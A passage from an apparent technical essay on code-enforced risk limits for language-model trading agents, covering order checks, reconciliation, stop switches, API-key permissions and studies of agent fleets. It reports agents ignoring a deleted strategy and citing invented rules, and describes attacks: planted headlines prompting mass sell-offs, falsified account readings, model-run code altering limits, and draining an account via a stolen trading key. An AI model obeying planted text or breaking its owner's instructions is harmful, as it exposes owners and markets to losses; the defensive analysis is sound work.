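Some limits do harm when the layer applies them to exits. If the account somehow holds 0.5 BTC, the $4,000 order limit would block selling it all at once. The layer should send such a sale as a reduce-only order and exempt it from the limits on notional, frequency and cumulative loss. If the position is part of a combination of options, the layer also has to check that selling it does not raise the worst possible loss.

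### Sending and reconciling

Once a proposal passes, the layer assigns the client order identifier, saves the order, and sends it. If no reply arrives, it looks the order up by its identifier before trying again.

Reconciliation means comparing the layer's record of orders and positions with the exchange's, and correcting the layer's record where the two differ. The expected position is the last confirmed position, plus purchases and minus sales since then. The layer should compare this with the exchange's figure after every order, before every model turn and after every restart.

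| Layer's record | Exchange's record | Possible cause | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 BTC | 0.05 BTC | No discrepancy | Continue |
| 0 | 0.05 BTC | A lost reply hid a fill | Find the order and confirm that a stop exists |
| 0.05 BTC | 0 | A stop triggered | Find the sale, then correct the record |
| 0.05 BTC | 0, with no sale listed | The program read the wrong account | Block purchases and alert the owner |

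*Trade in Minutes! Rationality-Driven Agentic System for Quantitative Financial Trading* (2025) fetches the account's state directly from the exchange, so its trading bots can restart at any time without losing track of their positions. This is a good way to recover, but a program with no record of its own could not detect the error in the last row or tell which of its orders still lacked a reply when it crashed.

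Since a fill can arrive between readings, the layer should read again after a few seconds before raising an alarm.

### What the log contains

The system in O'Reilly's article gives each decision a number that links the snapshot, the proposal, the version of the limits, the result of each check, the order identifier and the exchange's reply. Because all the inputs are saved, a developer can rerun the checks and should get the same results. They can also test new limits on old proposals to see which orders those limits would have blocked.

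The log needs protection from later changes. In *mandate*, each entry depends on a hash of the earlier ones, so editing or deleting a single entry breaks the hash chain. Jackson points out that anyone who can write to the file can still replace the whole log and recompute every hash. Preventing this requires a copy on another device that accepts new entries but blocks changes to old ones.

### Rejecting or trimming an oversized order

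The layer can reject an oversized proposal or reduce it to the largest permitted order. In Borjigin and colleagues' design, it returns ALLOW, LIMIT or BLOCK. In one of their examples, a strategy's proposal has a leverage of 5 and a slippage allowance of 0.80%. The layer returns LIMIT and cuts the leverage to 1 and the slippage allowance to 0.30%. *Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents* (2026) describes a similar layer that can clip a decision, block it or add a note to it.

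In the example account, the trimmed quantity is the smallest of the proposed quantity, the quantity allowed by the order limit, and the remaining room under the position limit. For the 0.5 BTC proposal, with a fresh quote of 60,000 bid and 60,010 ask, this is

min(0.5, 4,000 / 60,010, 0.10 − 0 − 0) ≈ 0.066 BTC,

rounded down to three decimals. If the model meant to write 0.05, the trimmed order is 32% larger than intended. Rejecting the proposal buys nothing.

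If the execution layer trims oversized orders, every large error becomes the biggest order that the limits allow. When a planted headline makes the model order 50 BTC, for example, trimming still leaves an order for 0.066 BTC. A quantity ten times the usual size is evidence of a mistake that may also have affected the side or the price. Rejection is therefore the better default for orders that open a position. Trimming makes sense when the excess is small, such as a $4,003 order against a $4,000 limit. In an options spread, code must reduce all parts in the same proportion, because trimming only the protective purchase would raise the possible loss.

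Borjigin and colleagues tested their middleware on 15-minute Binance prices for bitcoin and ether perpetuals from September to December 2025. They mixed out-of-scope requests, such as ones for excessive leverage, into the strategy's normal orders. The account fell at most 3.2% below its peak with the middleware, compared with 46.4% without it, yet 72.8% of the out-of-scope requests still counted as successful.

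The loss was probably smaller largely because the middleware caps leverage and order size, which keeps positions smaller. The middleware blocked no legitimate requests, but that count may leave out requests it trimmed. The test is reasonable evidence that caps reduce losses in a replay, but most of the unwanted requests got through. Three of the five authors work at the trading firm True Trading.

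### Who sets the size

The layer can set the quantity itself, so that the model does not have to write it. One method is to fix the loss at the stop. With a permitted loss of $60 and a stop 2% below a purchase at 60,010, the quantity is

60 / (60,010 × 0.02) ≈ 0.05 BTC.

The model then proposes only the instrument and direction, so it cannot misplace a decimal point in the quantity. But if it can choose the stop distance, it still controls the size. A stop at 0.2% instead of 2% would increase the quantity to about 0.5 BTC. The size limits must therefore apply after this calculation.

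The prediction-market agent that Wang and colleagues built asks a model for a probability and calculates the stake from it. Each contract pays $1 if the chosen outcome occurs. With model probability p, contract price q and capital W, the stake is

¼ × max(0, (p − q) / (1 − q)) × W.

The agent bets a quarter of the Kelly stake, which gives the highest long-run growth if the probability is correct, because its probability is an estimate. In one archived decision, a contract cost $0.346 and the model gave it an 82% chance of paying. The formula gave a stake of 18.1% of the capital, or $1,812 for an account of $10,000. If the true probability was 34.6%, the correct stake was zero. The calculation is deterministic, but an error in the probability still carries over to the stake, so the agent also needs a cap.

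### What the model reads after a refusal

When the execution layer refuses an order, the refusal enters the model's context as text and may affect its next proposal. The text should state that the layer sent no order and give the current position. Otherwise the model may act as if the order had been filled or the request had timed out. Fixed wording is safer than passing on outside text, which could contain planted instructions.

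When the layer refuses a proposal, its next step should depend on the reason. If the quote was stale, the layer can send the model a new snapshot and let it submit one more proposal. The settings in O'Reilly's article include this option. If the quantity was many times the limit, the layer should end the turn and alert the owner. The design in the article likewise discards an oversized proposal and notifies a person.

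Telling the model the exact limit helps it write valid orders, but after a refusal it may propose an order just below the limit, which has the same effect as trimming the original order. The layer can state its limits at the start of each turn, when they help the model plan, and allow no second purchase after a serious size error. It should also end a loop of refused proposals after two or three attempts.

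### When the layer cannot read the account

Without the position, open orders and equity, the layer cannot calculate exposure or loss, so it should refuse every purchase. It must also distinguish a failed request from a response that lists no positions, because treating an unknown position as zero would let purchases through.

Refusing an exit can cost money too. If the layer can send orders but cannot read the position, it can send a reduce-only order for the last known quantity, and the exchange will prevent it from selling more than it holds. If the layer cannot connect to the exchange at all, only stops already placed there can protect the position.

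In Jackson's *mandate*, a supervisor program closed trades at stop levels stored when they opened. It contained no model and could not open positions. On 3 September 2026, three of the agent's runs failed because of model outages, while the supervisor closed eight positions within 15 minutes. But the supervisor still needed the connection to the broker. When that connection failed for 90 minutes of market hours on 31 August, neither program could act.

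The paper-trading account fell from $100,000 to $85,529 in a week, a loss of 14.5%. According to Jackson, every position stayed within the signed caps. The checks limited the possible loss on each position but could not make the strategy profitable.

### DX Terminal Pro

DX Research Group (DXRG) ran a much larger system with real money. DXRG (2026) announced in a press release that a 21-day event called DX Terminal Pro would start on 24 February 2026. Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) report in *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* that users funded 3,505 agents with ETH. The agents traded 12 tokens, for a total volume of about $20 million.

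Each user's money sat in a vault, a program on the Base blockchain that holds funds and enforces rules on their use. The agents traded against pools of tokens instead of an order book. Each trade, called a swap, exchanged one token for another at a price that depended on the amounts in the pool. The system called the model about 12 to 15 times an hour, and each time the model had to return exactly one action: buy, sell or observe.

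Code outside the model checked the format of each answer, the token, the balance, position limits and slippage. The agent's side used a key with an "operator" role, which could submit swaps but not withdraw funds, change settings or transfer ownership. Someone who stole this key could not send the ETH to their own address, but could still lose it through bad trades.

The vaults had hard limits on trade size, which users could set from 5% to 100%, and on slippage, which they could set from 0.10% to 50%. At the loosest settings, one swap could spend all the available ETH and return tokens worth half the expected amount. Per-trade limits also don't cap the total cost of repeated trades. Each swap carried a 2.3% fee, so ten purchases and ten sales of the whole balance would cost about 37% of it in fees, even if prices didn't change.

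Users also had a Trade Size slider, which only changed the prompt. Agents spent about 2% of their available ETH at the lowest setting and about 95% at the highest. The slider therefore affected trade size on average, but only the separate hard limit could block an individual trade that was too large.

Barton and colleagues report a settlement success rate of 99.9%, meaning the share of submitted swaps that the blockchain completed. The rate excludes malformed answers that the system could not parse, trades that its checks refused, and decisions to observe, which involve no transaction.

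Suppose a model makes 1,000 attempts to trade. The checks block 200, the system submits 800, and 799 settle. The settlement rate is 99.9%, even though only 79.9% of the attempts settled. The 99.9% figure is good evidence that the system can reliably complete the trades it accepts. It doesn't measure how often the model proposes a valid trade, follows its user's wishes or makes money.

A separate internal test measured whether a model could construct a correct swap. Claude 4 succeeded in 87% of cases and Claude 4.6 in 96%. Adding the operating code, with its checks and retry rules, raised the success rate to 99.9%. This suggests that the code removed most of the newer model's remaining errors, though DXRG tested its own system.

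Checks on individual accounts did not prevent the agents from making the same trades at about the same time. On the third day, 1,544 of 3,454 active vaults bought the same token within an hour. During the event, there were also 3,878 episodes in which at least ten vaults sold the same token within ten minutes. A trade can be within its owner's limits and still be filled at a worse price because many similar agents are making the same trade.

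### A prediction-market agent with five constraints

The agent from Wang and colleagues, called Raven-Agent, trades on the prediction market Polymarket. Deterministic code outside the prompt applies five hard constraints:

- a cap on the notional of each trade
- a cap on total open exposure
- a cap on all contracts tied to the same event
- a stop-loss that closes a position after a set percentage loss
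- a halt on new positions when the account has fallen too far from its peak.

The event cap matters because several contracts can lose together. The agent's archive includes separate contracts on oil reaching $100, $105, $110 and $120 in the same month, and four small bets against them could all lose if oil rose sharply. The code also refuses orders based on stale data and orders for contracts outside a permitted list.

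Wang and colleagues tested the trading rules on archived decisions from the agent's live use. They kept the markets, prices and model probabilities the same, and changed only which trades to make and how much to stake. They held each position until the event resolved, or valued it at market on a fixed date. The "edge" in the table is the model's probability minus the contract's price.

| Trading rule | Trades | Total stake | Return on stake | 95% interval |
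|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 on every positive edge | 58 | $580 | −10.7% | −24.7% to +3.2% |
| Stakes proportional to edge | 58 | $580 | −55.5% | −71.8% to −29.2% |
| $10 on edges above 5 points | 48 | $480 | −9.3% | −25.1% to +6.8% |
| Raven-Agent's checks, $10 stakes | 42 | $420 | −4.7% | −20.6% to +11.5% |
| Raven-Agent's checks and sizing | 42 | $820 | +15.9% | +3.8% to +30.0% |

With $10 stakes, the checks reduced the loss from 10.7% to 4.7%, but the intervals overlap widely. Most of the improvement came from sizing, which turned a $20 loss on the selected trades into a $131 gain. Sizing by edge without the checks did far worse than equal stakes, because it put the most money on confident forecasts that turned out wrong.

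The profitable result is promising but comes from only 42 trades. The intervals were also calculated by resampling individual trades, so they may be too narrow if several trades depended on the same event. A larger replay of 132 selected trades at $10 each returned 5.9%, with an interval from −4.5% to +16.1%, but it did not test the sizing rule. In live use, the agent had made $53.92 across 20 predictions, too few to judge its profitability.

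The replay also did not measure how well the five constraints stop faulty orders. It compared profits from different trading rules and did not insert wrong quantities, duplicate orders or planted text. Hua and colleagues describe a similar gap in research on order execution by agents, where most evidence comes from backtests, replays and dry runs.

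## Should the limits sit outside the model?

An execution layer takes time to build, delays every order and sometimes refuses a good one. An owner could avoid all this by writing the limits into the prompt and relying on the model to respect them. The argument against doing so has four premises:

1. Models sometimes break their instructions.
2. Other people can write into what a model reads.
3. Code can compute some harmful properties of an order exactly, such as its size.
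4. If the model cannot change that code, the code can refuse every order that has those properties.

If all four are true, the owner should enforce limits on those properties in code. The argument does not cover anything that code cannot compute, such as whether a trade is a good idea.

### Models sometimes break their instructions

Some of the evidence comes from DXRG's fleet of agents, which traded perpetual futures mostly with simulated money. Barton and colleagues found that one agent opened 31 of 32 positions under a strategy its user had deleted, and still cited the deleted text three weeks later. Users could also set how often their agents traded, but the agents routinely exceeded that setting when the user's written strategy called for more trades. This second case is less clear because the two instructions conflicted and the agent had to break one.

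The study's main finding on risk is that median leverage was the same whether the market had been calm or volatile. Barton and colleagues sorted 6,400 closed positions into six equal groups by market volatility in the 24 hours before entry, and median leverage was 5 in every group. The table compares the least and most volatile groups, with the standard deviation of hourly returns as the typical hourly move.

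| | Calmest sixth | Most volatile sixth |
|---|---|---|
| Typical hourly price move | 0.31% | 1.75% |
| Median leverage | 5 | 5 |
| Median notional | $3,500 | $5,000 |
| Share ending in liquidation | 0.7% | 4.3% |
| Median result | −0.11% | −0.98% |

At a leverage of 5, a typical hourly price move equals 1.5% of a position's margin in the calmest markets and 8.8% in the most volatile ones. To keep that share at 1.5% in the most volatile markets, the agents would have had to cut their leverage to about 0.9.

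The agents mostly used the leverage their users had chosen and did not adjust it to the market. Leverage rose with the user's risk setting, and when a user named a leverage in the written strategy, the agent followed it closely. The liquidations also depended on settings. Momentum strategies at the highest trading frequency made up about 11% of positions but 128 of the 205 liquidations. About 18% of these positions were liquidated, compared with none of the 411 momentum positions at lower frequencies. These results are good evidence that an owner can't count on a model to trade smaller in volatile markets, but weak evidence that models break explicit instructions.

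DXRG also tried to fix the problem through the prompt, which required the model to work out how far the price could move before liquidation and state this distance before opening a position. Agents stated the distance in 45% of the turns in which they opened a position, but these positions were the same size as the others. They ended in liquidation 5.8% of the time, compared with 1.2% for positions opened without the statement.

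These two rates show that stating the distance is correlated with liquidation, but not that it causes it. Barton and colleagues think that agents mostly stated the distance when they were about to trade aggressively, which could explain the whole difference. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 8% of aggressive trades and 0.5% of cautious ones end in liquidation, whether or not the agent states the distance. If 71% of the trades with a statement are aggressive, and only 9% of those without one, the two liquidation rates are 5.8% and 1.2%. To measure the effect of the statement, a researcher would have to randomly assign which agents are required to make it. The unchanged position sizes are better evidence that this prompt did not restrain the agents.

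### Would better prompts and models be enough?

An owner might reply that these problems are specific to particular prompts and models, and that developers will fix them. Barton and colleagues reported, for example, that changes to the prompt and surrounding software at DX Terminal Pro cut the share of sales that cited invented rules from 57% to 3%.

Models also differ in consistency. In a June 2026 test, DXRG replayed the same market situations to several models and did not let them stay out of the market. Claude Fable 5 changed its choice between repeats in 35% of cases, while two Qwen models did so in about 90–95%. However, a related replay of 416 situations found no measurable difference in the quality of three models' trading decisions. Neither test measured how often the models broke a limit.

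A low error rate can still produce errors when an agent trades often. Suppose the example agent sends an order on each of its 96 daily turns, or 2,880 in 30 days, and each order has an independent probability p of a wrong quantity. The chance of at least one wrong quantity in that month is

1 − (1 − p)^2,880.

This is 94% if one order in 1,000 is wrong, 25% if it is one in 10,000, and 0.3% if it is one in a million.

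Even at an error rate of one in a million, a check on order size is worth having. An order for 5 BTC instead of 0.05 could cost the account about $7,070 in a liquidation. If every wrong quantity had this result, the expected loss would be about $20 a month (0.00288 errors × $7,070). The $4,000 order limit would prevent this loss without affecting the agent's usual $3,000 purchases. A better model would trigger the check less often, but the check would still cost almost nothing. The objection is stronger against limits that often block good trades.

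### Other people can write into what a model reads

A trading agent reads news, tool replies and account data, some of which outsiders may be able to alter. *TradeTrap* (Yan, Mei and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when the account data is false. The researchers gave each agent $5,000 and replayed one month of prices for about 100 US shares.

One agent always read that it held no shares of a certain stock, so it kept buying more. It returned 9.8%, compared with 7.8% when its readings were correct, but only because prices rose. Its largest holding in a single stock also rose from 39% to 63% of its portfolio. A second agent, which followed a fixed sequence of steps, always read that it held some shares, so it kept selling. It actually built up a growing short position, and its $5,000 fell to $1,928.82, a loss of 61%.

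This was a backtest without fees or slippage, and it assumed that someone could alter the account readings, which is usually harder than planting a headline. It is good evidence of what false readings can do, but not of how often attackers manage to create them. An ordinary bug can have the same effect, such as when a program queries the wrong address and always finds a position of zero.

Limits in code would not have helped if they had used the same false readings. They need their own reading of the account or a record of fills that the attacker cannot alter. A rule against selling more than the account owned would have stopped the second agent's short sale if it had used the true holding.

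Planting a headline takes much less access. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena gave three models a position of 300 shares, recent prices and, in half the cases, an unsourced headline saying that regulators were investigating the company. DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash sold in every case with the headline, and GPT-5.6 Luna sold in 77% of them. When a model sold, it sold all or nearly all the shares. Luna never traded without the headline. A different prompt, in which a risk manager urged the model to protect capital, did not stop the two models tested with it from selling.

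Selling on such news can be reasonable, since the report could have been true, but it lets an outsider who can post a false report choose when these agents sell.

Wang and Saxena also replayed four hoaxes that had moved real markets. All three models sold on the fake press release that cost Emulex $2.2 billion of market value in 16 minutes in 2000. Luna almost always held its shares after a 2013 tweet from the Associated Press's hacked account and a false report of an explosion at the Pentagon, usually because the reports were unconfirmed. Gemini sold in 28% of cases when the 2013 tweet named Barack Obama, but in 96% when "the President" replaced his name. When it did not sell on the original wording, its response usually mentioned the 2013 hack or called the tweet a hoax. A model can recognise a famous hoax from its training data, but that does not protect it against a new one.

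### One headline and 400 agents

Wang and Saxena then simulated a market in which hundreds of agents traded according to the three models' measured decisions. The simulation runs for an hour and has one asset, whose value stays at $100. Each agent holds 300 shares, makes a decision every four minutes and sells its whole position in one order. For every dollar the price is below $100, other traders buy 80 shares a second.

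The speed of the selling determines whether the price crashes. A seller who spreads 120,000 shares over ten minutes sells 200 a second, and the price must fall about $2.50 before other traders buy at that rate. In the simulation, this sale lowered the price by 2.6%. The 400 agents together hold 120,000 shares, but after the fake headline they sell most of them within about four minutes. The simulation also makes prices react more strongly to orders as volatility rises. With 400 agents, the price fell by about 9.6% on average, and every run produced a crash, defined as a price at least 5% below the true value.

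Wang and Saxena tried three controls. The hard limits cap each agent at 300 shares and stop it from trading once it has lost 3% of a full position. A price freeze blocks all new orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp fall, without calling a model. The third control lets an agent act on a headline only if a second source confirms it. The table shows how far the price fell at its lowest point, on average, with 400 DeepSeek agents, for the headline and for two large sales that the agents did not start.

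| Controls | Fake headline | 120,000 shares sold over 10 minutes | 220,000 shares sold over 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| No controls | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Hard limits | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Price freeze | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Second source | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Hard limits and price freeze | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

The hard limits prevented most of the crashes caused by the headline, but 6% of runs still crashed because the agents sold before any of them had lost 3%. Adding the price freeze prevented the rest. Confirming the news was the most effective safeguard against the headline but did nothing against the two large sales, because there the agents reacted to prices.

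This partly answers the objection that owners should filter the news instead of limiting the orders. Filtering helps, but it can miss false reports. When the second-source check failed for half of the 400 agents, 88% of runs still crashed. The four real hoaxes came through a wire service, a hacked news account and fake verified accounts, so checking the source's name would probably not have stopped any of them.

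The size of the effect depends on assumptions that make a crash more likely. When each agent ran on its own cycle of one to ten minutes, only 13% of runs with 400 agents crashed, but 97% did with 600. Each simulated agent holds $30,000 of one stock, about 18 times the average balance of an agentic account at Robinhood. In a market five times deeper, the crash took 1,500 agents. Together they held $45 million of one stock, compared with just over $250 million in all of Robinhood's agentic accounts. The simulation is therefore good evidence that one headline can set off a rush of sales by similar agents, but weak evidence that today's agents could crash a heavily traded stock.

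### What code can compute exactly

Code can calculate an order's notional value, the largest position it could lead to, the day's total trading and the account's fall from its peak. These results are exact as long as the inputs are correct.

Predicting whether a trade will go badly is much less reliable. Barton and colleagues trained a program to read written orders and flag the 10% most likely to end in liquidation. It caught 71 of the 205 liquidations, but only 11% of the orders it flagged ended in liquidation. Blocking every flagged order would have refused about eight harmless orders for each liquidation avoided. Such a program might help choose which orders a person should review, but it would work poorly as a hard limit.

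Exact limits control how much an agent trades, but it can still lose money steadily without exceeding any of them, as the options account in Jackson's *mandate* did. DXRG's fleet had lost about $217,000, most of it imaginary, by late July 2026, and would still have lost about $148,000 without fees.

The example account could lose money in the same way. Suppose the agent alternates between buying and selling $4,000 of bitcoin on its 96 daily turns, and each order loses 0.1% through fees, the spread or bad timing. Each order costs $4, so the day's loss is

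96 × $4,000 × 0.001 = $384.

No order exceeds the $4,000 limit, and the position never exceeds 0.067 BTC, below the 0.10 BTC limit. Even strict size limits do not cap how often the agent trades.

A cumulative limit caps total orders or losses over time. The table shows when different limits would stop this agent. Each limit blocks new purchases but always allows the sale that closes a position.

| Limit | Orders before it stops the agent | Loss by then |
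|---|---|---|
| $4,000 per order | never stops it | $384 a day |
| 0.10 BTC position | never stops it | $384 a day |
| $40,000 traded per day | 10 | $40 |
| 6 purchases per day | 12 | $48 |
| 2% loss per day | 52 | $208 |
| 4% below the account's peak | 102, on the second day | $408 |

The 4% limit does not stop the agent on the first day because $384 is only 3.84% of the account. The limits on purchases and money traded stop it sooner because they don't depend on accumulated losses. But they reset daily, so the agent could lose $40 or $48 each day for months. An account that lost 2% of its value every day would lose about 45% in 30 days. The limit based on the account's peak does not reset overnight, so the owner should combine it with a daily limit on trading.

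Limits cap how much money the owner can lose through the agent's poor judgement before having a chance to intervene. The objection is right that they do not improve that judgement.

### Code can fail too

Trading code with no language model has caused far larger losses than the ones above. On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a US broker that handled about 10% of trading in US-listed shares, lost control of the program that sent its orders to the market. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the US securities regulator, the SEC, describes how it happened.

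The program, called a router, split each customer's "parent" order into smaller "child" orders. The fault developed over nine years:

1. In 2003 Knight stopped using a router function called Power Peg but left its code in place.
2. In 2005 Knight moved the code that counted how much of a parent order had traded. Power Peg needed this count to know when to stop, but Knight did not test it again.
3. In July 2012 Knight installed new code that reused the flag that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the installation.
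4. On 1 August, orders with that flag reached the eighth server and switched on the old code. It kept sending child orders after the parent orders had been filled.

In 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades, or about 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and a short position of about $3.15 billion. It lost more than $460 million.

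Knight had warnings and limits that could have prevented much of this. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. The account that collected the unwanted trades had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to the code that sent orders. A monitoring program showed the growing position but could not stop the router. Staff then removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which switched on Power Peg there too.

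The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty against Knight in its first case under Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings. The rule requires brokers to check single orders and to block orders that are too large in total over a short period or look like duplicates.

Knight's case shows that deterministic code can be unsafe, because faulty code can repeat the same mistake thousands of times before anyone reacts. But the case also supports enforced limits, since an automatic block at $2 million would have stopped the orders long before the position reached billions. Knight had checks at earlier stages, but the error arose in the router, after the orders had passed them.

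An execution layer could fail if its retry code sent an approved order repeatedly. The last check therefore has to run immediately before the layer sends each order, including retries. This check should also compare the orders sent with the orders approved. If the layer has approved six purchases and is about to send a seventh, it should stop and alert the owner. A separate limit at the broker or exchange gives some protection if the whole layer fails.

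The fourth premise also requires that the model cannot change the code, but in some systems it can. In ContestTrade, one of the academic designs whose code Wang and Saxena examined, a tool runs the model's Python code in the same process as the rest of the program. FinRobot's default assistants also run code the model writes, without a sandbox (a restricted environment) or a person's approval. A planted headline could lead such a model to write code that alters a limit or reads a key. Neither release can send orders, but a developer who connected one to a broker would first have to prevent this.

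### When a limit blocks a justified exit

Limits can also cost money when they work as designed. Suppose the example account holds 0.10 BTC, and the model places a sell order after reading accurate bad news. If a price freeze blocks the order for ten minutes and bitcoin falls 5% from $60,000 in that time, the account takes a $300 loss that the sale would have avoided.

The opposite mistake, letting through a sale prompted by false news, often costs less in a busy market. If a false headline makes the agent sell 0.10 BTC and the agent buys it back at the same quote, the account loses $1 in spread plus two fees. It loses more if the price rises before the agent buys back. Letting exits through is therefore usually better for a small account in a busy market, even though some will follow planted news.

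This changes when many agents hold the same thinly traded stock. In another test by Wang and Saxena, true news lowered the stock's value by 8%. Without controls, 400 agents pushed the price another 9.6–11.1% below its new value, and their investors ended up 4.2–5.9 percentage points worse off than if they had held the stock. With the price freeze and hard limits, the price ended within 0.1% of the new value. Blocking sales helped these investors because the agents' selling was causing much of the fall.

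Stop-losses did even more harm in the simulation. When every agent sold automatically after a 3% loss, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 shocks, because each group of sales lowered the price enough to trigger the next agents' stops. Wang and Saxena therefore recommend halting an agent's trading when it reaches its loss limit, without selling its position. This makes sense for a platform whose agents hold the same stock with the same settings. The example account is too small to set off such a chain in bitcoin, and a trading halt would leave its position open to further losses, so its owner should keep the stop-loss.

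The controls also interfered with normal trading. In a calm hour, the price freeze stopped 400 DeepSeek agents an average of 0.6 times and 400 Gemini agents an average of 2.4 times. In a separate simulated market, *TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) found that limits on individual orders and on their total size cut one model's legitimate two-sided trading by about 15%.

### The version of the argument that survives

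These objections show that code should not make every decision about risk. Code cannot tell whether a headline is true or a trade is wise, and a limit that tries to predict bad trades will block many good ones. Prompts are still useful for these judgments, and a model can also act as an extra safeguard. In one options agent that Wang and Saxena scored, a trade must pass ten checks in code before the program calls the model, whose only power is to veto the trade.

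A narrower claim still holds, namely that if an agent can send orders without a person's approval, its owner should use code to limit order size, total position, trading frequency and cumulative loss. The model must not be able to change this code, which must run immediately before each order is sent and fetch its own account data. The code should allow orders that close a small account's positions, as long as they reduce its risk. The evidence comes mostly from arithmetic, simulations and past failures of trading software, because none of these studies compared live agents with and without such limits.

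These limits make the example account's possible loss much smaller than the $7,070 that a misplaced decimal point could otherwise cost. Suppose the account has already lost just under $400, so the 4% limit still allows purchases, and the agent buys the maximum of 0.10 BTC. With a stop 2% below the purchase price, the account could lose about $120 more, for a total of about $520 plus fees and slippage, before the code refused further purchases. This assumes the stop is in place and fills near its trigger price.

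## Account permissions, human approval and stop switches

If the model and the owner's code both fail, only the exchange or broker, or a person who acts in time, can still protect the account. The exchange can refuse requests that a key does not permit, block the agent from the owner's other money, and cancel orders on request. A person can approve each order before it is sent, or shut the agent down.

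### Keys that can trade but not withdraw

Exchanges usually let the owner choose whether an API key can read the account, trade, or withdraw money. An agent needs only the first two. Kraken's MCP server also sorts its tools into groups, and according to Kraken, the default groups cannot place live orders or move funds. The owner has to add the "trade" group for live orders and should leave out the "funding" group, which can start withdrawals.

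Limiting the API key's permissions protects the account better than limiting the agent's tools. Kraken's server runs on the owner's computer, so an agent that can run commands there might restart it with more tools. If the key has no withdrawal rights, the exchange will still refuse a withdrawal.

A thief can take money from an account using a stolen API key that allows trading but not withdrawals. Suppose the thief owns a rarely traded token worth $0.10 and offers it for sale at $1. The thief then uses the key to make the account spend $4,000 on the token at that price. The account now holds tokens worth $400, and the thief has gained $3,600 before fees.

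Kraken recommends setting a list of permitted instruments and limits on position size on the API key itself. These settings repeat checks the execution layer already makes, but they still apply if that layer has a bug or someone copies the key. Many exchanges can also tie a key to particular internet addresses, so a copied key fails from any other address.

Some owners want a program to withdraw money, for instance to move profits to a savings wallet each month. Many crypto exchanges let owners list the wallet addresses that may receive withdrawals, and some delay withdrawals to newly added addresses. The list protects the money only if the program cannot use its API key to change the list.

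### A separate account for the agent

An owner with $100,000 can limit the amount at risk to $10,000 by giving the agent a separate account with that amount, provided the account cannot draw on the other $90,000. Automatic transfers that refill the account after each loss would remove this limit, as would margin shared between the accounts. Wang and Saxena recommend that an agent's account never use buying power from the owner's main account.

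The loss can also exceed the balance if the account sells options. Wang and Saxena cite a fund that had sold uncovered options on natural gas when the gas price jumped 18% in 2018. The fund told about 290 clients that their balances were gone and that they might also owe money to their clearing broker. A $10,000 account that sells five uncovered puts, each with a possible loss of $9,900, could lose $49,500.

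According to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*, a connected agent can trade only in a separate account, but it can read all of the customer's accounts, including their account numbers, positions and order history. The separate account therefore limits trading losses but does not keep the customer's other finances private. Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work* warns that data shared with an outside AI provider leaves the broker's security environment.

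### What a stop switch stops

An owner can stop an agent in several ways, but only one removes the risk of a position that is already open.

| Action | New orders | Resting orders | Open positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down the agent's program | Stop, unless someone else has the key | Stay | Stay |
| Revoke the key | Stop for that key | Often stay, depending on the exchange | Stay |
| Cancel all orders | Can continue | Go, often including stop-losses | Stay |
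| Close all positions | Can continue | Stay, unless cancelled separately | Go |

Cancelling every open order can increase losses. Suppose the example account holds 0.05 BTC bought at 60,010, with a stop-loss that sells it at 58,800 and an open bid for another 0.05 BTC at 59,500. The owner notices strange behaviour while the highest bid is 60,000, and bitcoin then falls to 55,000. The table shows the result of four responses, excluding fees and slippage.

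| Owner's response | What happens | Loss at 55,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | The stop sells 0.05 BTC, but the bid has bought another 0.05 BTC | $285.50 |
| Cancels all orders | The account keeps 0.05 BTC without a stop | $250.50 |
| Cancels only the bid | The stop sells the position | $60.50 |
| Cancels all orders and sells | The account sells at 60,000 | $0.50 |

A stop switch should cancel orders that could open or enlarge a position and leave protective orders in place. The owner can then decide whether to close the position with a reduce-only order. Selling automatically is reasonable for a small bitcoin position, but it could be expensive for a thinly traded option.

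Revoking the execution layer's key also stops the layer from cancelling orders or selling. If no other key is available, the owner should first block new proposals, then cancel the risky orders, deal with the position, and revoke the key last. If someone has stolen the key, the owner should revoke it at once and do the rest through the exchange's website or a second key. In both cases, the owner should then check the exchange's own list of orders and positions, because an order can fill before its cancellation arrives.

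Some brokers let customers switch off the whole agent. At the launch in May 2026, Robinhood (2026) said customers could disable their agents instantly. The comparison site Finder says this takes one tap and that every trade triggers a phone notification. The switch helps only if the customer sees the notification in time, so an agent that trades at night needs one that can be triggered without its owner.

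### Timers that cancel orders

Several crypto exchanges, including Kraken and Hyperliquid, offer a timer that cancels an account's resting orders unless the trading program keeps renewing it. If the program sets the timer to 60 seconds and renews it every 20 seconds, the exchange cancels the orders 40 to 60 seconds after a crash. Without the timer, the example agent's bid could stay open until the owner noticed the crash.

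The execution layer has to renew the timer, because the model runs only every 15 minutes. It should do so only after checking that the price feed is still updating and the account readings still match. Renewing on a fixed schedule would keep the timer from expiring even if one of these checks would have failed.

A timer that cancels stop-losses along with other orders removes the position's protection when the program is least able to replace it. The developer can check whether a timer does this by letting it expire on a testnet with a stop-loss and another order open. If it cancels the stop-loss, the timer is safe only when the account has no position or a separate program can restore the stop-loss. A short interruption in the connection can also trigger the timer unnecessarily. An opening order cancelled this way usually loses only its place in the queue.

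### What 26 options agents enforce

In an October 2026 study, Wang and Saxena measured how many systems come with controls like these. Six GitHub searches returned 765 projects. A keyword filter reduced these to 468, and reading those left 215 in which a language model takes part in options decisions.

The study then scored 26 systems: all eight broker interfaces that Wang and Saxena found, both academic systems, all seven open-source projects with at least 20 stars, and nine smaller projects chosen for variety. Some of the 26 were found through broker documentation and other searches.

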